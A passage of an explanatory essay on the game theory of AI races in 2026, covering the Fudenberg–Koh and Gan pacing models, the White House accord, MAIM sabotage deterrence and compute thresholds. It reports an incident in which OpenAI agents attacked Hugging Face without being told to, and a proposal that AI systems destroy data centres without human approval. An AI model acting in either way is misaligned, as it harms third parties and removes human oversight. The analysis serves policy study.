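We can learn little from either experiment about how often a company or a government would cut corners. The human players were individuals, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, playing for small sums over a few minutes, with no regulators, shareholders or colleagues to object. The setback also hit only the winner, whereas in the models by Armstrong, Tan and Roussel the catastrophe hits everyone, and the experiment did not test how people respond to that. The experiment can still provide evidence against a general claim, such as that people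 in a race reliably become more careful when the penalty for carelessness goes up. It also gives a reason to look for imitation of unsafe behaviour in real companies, where investigators would need different evidence, such as internal records of why a safety test was shortened.

### Whether it is a race at all

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to describing AI competition as a race, because it has no end point comparable to the Moon landing. They argue that a country could turn a temporary lead into lasting victory only by conquering or crippling its rival, a different goal from winning a race and one that few politicians admit to.

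Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. The release itself showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Leads of decades exist in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but Arbel and Tokson think these depend more on factories and tacit skill than on ideas that can be shared in a paper.

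Their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself, which might let a leader pull away. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Whether they would was already an open question a few months later. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 468* that a start-up's automated research system, given more than 4,000 hours on advanced chips, had beaten the human benchmark on a test of improving small language models.

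Some modellers have answered that a race model does not need a finish line. Clark summarises a 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, in which two firms earn profits continuously until a disaster ends them for both. If the firms do not trust each other much, they race until the disaster, although neither can ever win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms likewise choose their speed at every moment with no end point, and racing forever can still be the only equilibrium.

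Another answer is that the older models can already represent Arbel and Tokson's main point, because enmity is low if a lead is worth little. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety when enmity, *e*, is 0.1. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with equal rivals and the other settings unchanged, a mutual pause is an equilibrium even at *C* = 0 once the winner's advantage falls below about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. On this reading, Arbel and Tokson have proposed a value for a parameter that the modellers left open.

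The formula also shows that leaks can reduce safety. If leaks shrink the leader's advantage from, say, 0.2 to 0.1 while the rivals still care as much about winning, the leader's safety falls by half. If knowledge spreads so fast that the prize loses its value, however, safety goes up.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that calling AI development a race helps make it one, since each government sees the other's investment as hostile and responds. This argument is harder to fit into these models, which all treat enmity as a fixed number that the players cannot change. If speeches about winning raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, a leader 0.2 ahead would cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.2, but no equation in the model describes how speeches affect enmity.

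### Using a model without believing its numbers

Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the harm a catastrophe would cause, so none of these models can forecast what AI developers will do. These models can still show under what conditions a policy would backfire. Economists have since calibrated some related models for the debate about pacing.

Suppose a government restricts a rival's access to advanced chips, increasing its own lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity stays at 0.4, the leader can raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.75. But if hostility over the restrictions raises enmity to 1, its safety falls to 0.3. The policy makes the race safer only if enmity stays below 0.6. These figures are invented, and an official could not look up the real ones, but could still ask how much hostility the restrictions would cause and whether the extra lead would be worth it.

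## Proposals in 2026 to slow frontier AI together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees working on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) at leading AI companies signed a joint statement. They warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, which is the predicament that race models describe. By the end of September, several rival executives had endorsed slowing down together, the leaders of the United States and China had met in Washington, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House that did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

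### What people asked for and signed

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of AI companies wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several co-founders of Anthropic. They did not ask for a slowdown, and they left open what the tools would measure and who would decide when to use them.

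John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate, a reason Schelling would have recognised. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, and in September he set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons for it. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak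 for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies keep their commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of the three steps includes a figure for the rate of progress.

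Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to go public. A leading company can sincerely want a slowdown and still benefit from one that preserves the companies' current order.

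AI was among the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that month (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Fear of catastrophe had put it at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, though the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

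On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) mentions possible federal legislation later.

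Amodei went further in November 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### When two firms can hold back

A voluntary limit has to hold even when firms suspect that a rival will ignore it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh worked out the conditions under which two profit-seeking firms would limit their pace without a government forcing them to.

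Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds 1. The safety threshold, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters strike is the hazard, *λ*. A hazard of 0.05 a year means a roughly 5 per cent chance of disaster each year.

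A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when both advance.

In the simplest case the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both race, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*, but they live with the hazard *λ*. If both pace, they move along the threshold at speed *g*, so their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*) and there is no danger. With a discount rate of *r*, a stream of profit that starts at 1 is worth 1 divided by the discount rate plus the hazard minus the growth rate. So

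pacing together is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)), and

racing together is worth 1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Pacing is at least as good when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left-hand side is the danger that firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If safety advances half as fast as the firms could and *α* − *β* is 0.1, pacing is better once the hazard reaches 0.05. Below that level, no agreement to pace will last in the kind of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, because either firm can do better by racing, whatever the other does.

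A firm may prefer joint pacing and still be right to race. This can happen when it is slightly ahead, level with the safety threshold, and facing a rival that always races. If the firm slows to speed *g* for a short time, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth and avoids the hazard *λ* until the rival catches up. The rival's progress hurts the firm's profits either way, so *β* does not affect the choice. Slowing down is worthwhile only if *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, the hazard must be above 0.15.

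The table uses these invented values with a discount rate of 0.25, and measures worth in years of current profit.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.0 | 5.3 | Racing |
| 0.06 | 5.0 | 4.8 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 2.9 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.10, both firms would be a quarter better off if both paced, and both can work this out. But each should still race if it expects the other to race. As in Myerson's table, the mathematics doesn't determine the outcome, which depends on what the firms expect of each other. Schelling asked what leads two rivals to expect the same thing.

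A statement with 1,386 signatures does not change any of the numbers in the table, so it would not affect how these firms behave at a hazard of 0.04 or 0.20. It might affect their behavior at hazards between 0.05 and 0.15.

One of the paper's examples shows how likely a rival must be to reciprocate for a leader to gain by slowing down. The leader is on the safety threshold and its rival is a little behind. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader per unit of its current profit. Letting the rival catch up and then having to race anyway is worth 0.3396, or 1.5 per cent less. If the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, waiting is worth 0.370 by the same arithmetic. Fudenberg and Koh do not put a probability on the rival's response, but on these figures the leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to reciprocate.

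In Myerson's game of friendliness and aggression, the corresponding figure was 67 per cent. Trust is much less risky for a firm that can watch its rival and speed up again than for a player who chooses only once. In the pacing model, the threat that supports cooperation is a return to racing, not sabotage.

In this equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, which governments may dislike. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, an American government that wants pacing and a lasting lead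 cannot rely on this equilibrium for both.

Pacing also depends on the starting point. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose more by waiting for it than it is willing to accept, so it races forever. The model assumes that both firms can see the threshold. Real companies would first have to agree where it is, and they have no common measure of progress in safety research.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the range in which both equilibria exist falls from 0.05–0.15 to 0.01–0.03, because firms give up little by keeping pace with safety research. A government that cannot limit speed could still fund safety research, which would make a limit more attractive to the companies.

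### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it where the rival can see it. A firm that cheats on a pacing agreement can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Its rival then starts racing too, but cannot catch up.

With the values in the table and a hazard of 0.06, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no more than about six months. At 0.10 the limit is about three years, and at 0.20 pacing can be an equilibrium with any lag. Whenever there is a lag, racing together is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, under the weaker definition of equilibrium the paper uses for this case.

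These results support the first of Amodei's steps, embedded evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, an independent evaluator, as an example. An evaluator inside a company shortens the lag only if the company's rivals learn what the evaluator finds. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so its auditors may improve safety inside each company without making rivals more confident that nobody is cheating.

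In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing one another's capabilities usually makes teams take more risks, but those teams choose a safety level only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so knowledge also lets them punish a firm that cheats. A regulator deciding whether to make companies disclose their progress would need to know whether the companies are likely to adjust to one another during the race. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic on this point because frontier companies release several models a year.

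### Putting sizes on the race

Fudenberg and Koh did not estimate *λ*, *g* or anything else. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers into a model and applied it to the White House Accord.

Gan's model covers the period from the first AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to the first that surpasses human experts in every field. Three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Faster capability research gets a company to the end of this period sooner but leaves less time to accumulate safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

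The main inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and 5 per cent on safety, that their total computing power doubles every six months, and that the prize makes up half of what is at stake.

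Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. At full speed it totals 1.39, which corresponds to the 75 per cent chance. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25 per cent to a company because money comes sooner, and another 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning the prize improve. A company that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together, so it accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 percentage points. If one rule delays all three companies equally, none loses ground, and a cut of 0.25 points is enough.

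| What the companies do | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One cuts research to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at the others | 57% |
| All race, with 25% for safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| All follow the best rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| All follow the best rule with no deadline | 0.06% | 6% |

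With no deadline, the period would last 69 months instead of 18. A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to the halt that Amodei rejects. The rule that adds a year is closer to Amodei's proposal, and it would remove 28 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 for the slower rule.

The accord contains no speed limit, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. Gan estimates that if audits led every company to spend five times as much of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about 21 percentage points, even though the companies would respond by racing harder. If audits made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. By Gan's figures, an accord on safety alone could be worth having, but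 the signatories did not commit to any particular amount of safety research.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the jointly best pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### How far the numbers move

Gan chose the 50 per cent research share rather than deriving it from the companies' behaviour, then set how much arriving early improves a company's odds so that racing at that share would be an equilibrium. The model therefore shows what the contest would have to be like for companies to race this hard, but it is not evidence that they do. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

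The results depend heavily on some of the inputs. If the prize makes up a quarter of the stakes instead of half, and the other settings stay the same, racing companies spend about 8 per cent on research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent. If an early arrival counts for twice as much, they spend 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81 per cent. If safety research is a quarter less productive, they again spend 95 per cent and the chance is 89 per cent.

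If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. The gap between racing and the rule is then 21 percentage points, compared with 69 when the chance at full speed is 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, the contest for the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the gap, averaged over two methods of calculation, and the rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger it creates. At 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 44 per cent. This difference matters to a government choosing between making the prize depend less on speed and making companies pay for the danger they cause others.

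The fit fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because no value for the contest then makes a 50 per cent research share an equilibrium. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates are for AI development in general, and a full-speed race should be more dangerous, but someone who accepts them has reason to doubt that this calibration is realistic. The fit also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, and the median forecasts that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months.

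In the cases Gan reports, a common rule for all companies leaves much less risk than a race. The finding that a common rule lowers risk is more dependable than the estimates of how much, but it assumes that extra time produces useful safety knowledge. If safety research produced none, delay would only lengthen exposure to the danger, and companies would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule.

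Gan's rule also maximises only the companies' joint payoff. It leaves out the customers who would wait longer for better AI and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. Even meetings to agree safety standards, which the accord provides for, may raise antitrust concerns.

The two formal papers reach different conclusions about voluntary pledges. Gan argues that a pledge to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that it can hold if the danger is great enough and cheating is detected soon enough. Gan's companies choose one research share for the whole period and cannot react to a rival that breaks its word, so nothing in the model enforces a pledge. Because the result depends on this assumption, it does not prove that voluntary pacing must fail, and Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter it.

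### The case for restraint between states

Writers on law and policy have made a similar case for the United States and China, mostly in words rather than formal models. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be subject to verification, reporting and independent audit.

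Babic and Wong (2026) compare AI competition to a stag hunt, the kind of game in Myerson's first table. They argue that cooperation helps partly by preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman therefore proposes a pact that relies on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

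Wagman's condition describes the middle rows of the hazard table without algebra. The table also shows that Martin and Kelly's conclusion depends on how great the danger is. The case for restraint becomes much less dependent on trust only above the upper limit, 0.15 in the example. Below the lower limit, 0.05, it fails even between states that trust each other completely. A reader who thinks the danger is small can therefore reject the claim that restraint is rational without a logical error. Between the two limits, verification is a good answer because it gives each state a reason to expect restraint from the other.

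Proposals for confidence-building start with less ambitious measures. Before the World AI Conference, due to open in Shanghai in July, MacCarthy suggested that American and Chinese officials begin by sharing information about AI risks and ways to assess them, without expecting an agreement. Such talks and the incident hotline could help each government interpret an accident correctly. They would do less to reveal a secret programme, since a cheating government could keep sharing information about other things.

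An official in autumn 2026 could have taken something different from each of these writers. Amodei proposed a measure that a company could adopt immediately, and Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Fudenberg and Koh gave a reason to care how quickly rivals learn what the evaluators find, which is easy to miss when discussing safety inside a single company. Gan separated safety audits from limits on speed and showed roughly how differently the two might work. Martin and Kelly addressed how one government could check on another, which is not covered in either formal paper.

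Neither formal paper could have prompted the September proposals. Fudenberg and Koh's is dated 24 September, after Amodei's essay and five days before the accord, and Gan's is from November. Gan's claim that the accord will not slow the race is a prediction, which is unusual in this literature. The six signatories could help test it by publishing each year how they divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety.

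## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the worst penalty a cheating firm faces is that its rival starts racing again. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had already proposed a harsher penalty for states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if a state tries to gain dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that a state that expects this has little reason to try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

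MAIM is partly a forecast that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone advises it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments make the threat more orderly by discussing what would provoke them, agreeing on steps of escalation and opening their projects to inspection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees that such a standoff may be the default. Precedents for such sabotage include Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli operations against Iran's. Neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both could.

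A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the state making it can detect a dangerous project in time, can stop it, and is willing to accept the consequences of doing so. The rival must also believe all this.

### A line that both sides can see

According to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, MAD works partly because it has a clear red line, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. The nearest equivalent in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human researchers.

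MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that full automation of AI research is too late and too vague a red line. A government that waits for it has almost no margin for error, and a rival can approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Schelling's argument about poison gas, that "none" is an easier limit to agree on than "some", explains the difficulty. Developers have already crossed the all-or-nothing limit of "no AI in AI research", and "not fully automated" is a matter of degree, so a company could claim to comply by keeping one person to approve each experiment.

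Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. The comparison is weaker than it seems because everyone would notice a national blackout, and the only doubt would be how the United States would respond. A rival may not know that a recursion has happened inside a foreign company.

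Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is that governments have poor visibility into rival AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI points out that this is circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also cite projections that recursive AI improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They are right that poor visibility is dangerous even without MAIM, but a government that has promised to act on uncertain intelligence has more ways to start a war by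 mistake.

### Delay and punishment

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can disrupt AI development because it depends on a few huge, conspicuous data centres and a fragile supply of chips. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives this view some support, reporting that Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026 and threatened a $30 billion one there, which it did not destroy. So a state at war will treat data centres as targets, even in a third country, but this doesn't show whether China or the United States would attack one on the other's soil in peacetime.

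In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that the two countries could effectively sabotage each other's AI projects. He writes that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, since developers can repair the damage and resume. In the small sample of exercises its analyst had seen, teams playing the two countries regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development on both sides but never stopped it.

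Deterrence by denial persuades a state that its plan will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that the consequences will outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeds. Sabotage that only delays a project is weak denial, because a state that expects to dominate the world, or fears that its rival will, may accept a delay. The rival would then have to threaten targets other than AI, which MIRI considers far more dangerous. Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and a third RAND colleague had also objected in 2025 that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well try.

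Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that cannot be deterred, because the state would have to spend money on protection, might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and would reveal its intentions by hardening its project. The first two effects are reasons to expect a slower race, but not the assured malfunction that the name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) refers to.

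The nuclear comparison fails on the third point. Missile submarines made the Cold War more stable because they were safe from attack, and Mazarr wants to protect data centres in a similar way, by hiding, dispersing and defending them. The same measures could look like a drastic escalation to Hendrycks and Khoja, since a protected AI project might still win the race, while a submarine can only retaliate. Which side is right depends on how suddenly superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects it to come unevenly, through many small steps, while Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of months into a permanent one. *Against racing to AGI* welcomes the slowdown that mutual deterrence would bring, but warns that if projects become hard to sabotage quietly, the threat of missile attack will be the only deterrent left.

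### Whether anyone would give the order

Under MAD, a leader who does nothing is safe, and decides whether to retaliate only after an attack. Under MAIM, a leader has to act first. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption, but think it is a mistake to judge it by the standards of retaliation. For example, they think a victim doesn't need to be able to identify the saboteur, because the risk of losing the project deters either way.

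The threat of sabotage is in one respect more believable than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Field's submarine commander gains nothing by firing once his country has been destroyed, whereas a government that sabotages a rival in time still has something to save. The threat could pass Selten's test of credibility if the government believes it is about to lose everything.

The rival may not believe the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that leaders without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. If attitudes change in only one capital,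 the threat may fail to deter, and a government that is seriously afraid may strike while its rival still thinks it is bluffing.

The threat of sabotage also gives a government reason to speed up its project if it could finish before anyone disrupts it, and a rival who sees this has reason to strike sooner. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and Mazarr calls the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states might escalate too early, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war. They attribute the danger to the technology and hope that talks and a known sequence of milder steps will reduce it.

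Schelling also required that the harm stop if the adversary complies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) develops this idea, proposing that the United States reassure adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to trample them. That reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such promises would reassure Russia. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, but relies more on making each society able to withstand AI-related harm.

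### Data centres built within the rival's reach

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a treaty meant to fix several of these weaknesses. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause frontier AI research temporarily, Semafor reported. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to licensed sites, where each could audit the other.

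80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which the United States would build its new computing capacity in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's new capacity without bombing the other's homeland. Each could also switch off the other's chips. TheZvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" a version of MAIM. It is a more explicit version because the states agree beforehand on what counts as a violation and deliberately leave their data centres exposed.

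Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes Plan A, which pauses software progress while computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year before the pause could take two weeks. In 2040 it could take less than a day, so inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation would be too late.

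Forethought worries most about the decision to punish. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or leave them all standing and race. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from firing, but here the same fear would discourage China from punishing the United States. The exchange would also weaken China relative to the United States. China would start with about half as much computing power as the United States and end with about a tenth, once both had only the chips they held in storage.

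Forethought suggests that, as the stock of computing power grows, reliable AI systems could be programmed to destroy the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This is close to Schelling's ideal threat, which its maker cannot call off. It would also leave no person in the process to notice a false alarm.

### The threat inside a race model

Unlike the race models described so far, Philip Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) includes sabotage. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but sabotage is the dominant policy for both. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Room for cooperation appears only when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse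 or loss of control. In these games, as in MIRI's exercises, rivals sabotage each other while they race.

Tan's model, in which waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, helps to show how reliable sabotage would have to be. A simple extension gives each player a chance *q* of stopping the other's deployment. A stopped project does no harm, but its owner still loses the investment *I*. With Tan's other symbols unchanged,

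going first is worth (1 − *q*)(*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D*) − *I*, and

letting the rival try is worth −(1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe term *D* cancels out again, so waiting is better only when (1 − *q*)*πV* is less than *I*. The table keeps the earlier values, an investment of 10 and an even chance of success, and shows how large *q* must be for waiting to be better. The last column adds a punishment of 100 for a state whose project is stopped.

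| Value of the prize | Sabotage only | Sabotage and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 27% |
| 300 | 93% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 82% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern supports MIRI's worry. The more a state values superintelligence, the higher the chance of sabotage needed to deter it. Punishment lowers the required chance most when the prize is modest. If the prize is worth 100 and a faster project cuts the chance of being stopped from 80 to 50 per cent, going first becomes worth 15 more than waiting. A threat of sabotage therefore speeds up the race if moving faster helps a project escape it.

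Two other papers model agreements that hold under milder conditions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies an agreement enforced partly by mechanisms built into AI chips. Under its assumptions, which include at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a race, the agreement is stable if a state that defects has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. In this model, keeping the agreement is valuable in itself, while a player who holds back in Tan's example gets 0 at best.

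*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how high a detection rate inspectors need to deter cheating. If they would detect a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the project needs *w* months to break out, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With the paper's payoffs and a 12-month window, deterrence needs a rate of only about 0.032 a month. This gives a 32 per cent chance of detection, so a state that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would take a detection rate six times as high. Both countries racing remains an equilibrium even when inspections are good enough to deter cheating.

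This corrects the common assumption in the informal debate that deterrence needs near-perfect visibility. It also helps quantify Forethought's objection. If faster computers shortened the window from a year to two weeks and the payoffs stayed the same, inspectors would need a detection rate about 25 times as high to deter cheating.

The model, however, assumes that the other country responds once it has proof. The essays identified this as the weaker point by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence one condition at a time and asking what a leader would do at each. MIRI had listed unclear lines and doubtful resolve as problems in April 2025, before Root or *Agreements Have a Clock* appeared. Forethought's description of China's choice is a small game, solved by working backward from the last move, as Selten recommended. It shows without numbers that the injured country might prefer to do nothing.

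## How the legal compute thresholds were set

A treaty to slow AI, or a threat to sabotage it, depends on something outsiders can measure. Lawmakers needed the same thing to single out the most powerful models, and they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Extra legal duties apply above a set amount, called a compute threshold. The best-known thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

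### Counting the operations

Most AI training uses floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are sums on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is its FLOP per second, and training compute is the total, much as a car's distance is its speed multiplied by time:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Suppose a company runs 20,000 of these chips for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

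20,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The run passes 10^25 on its 47th day. To reach 10^26 in the same 100 days, the company would need about 93,000 chips.

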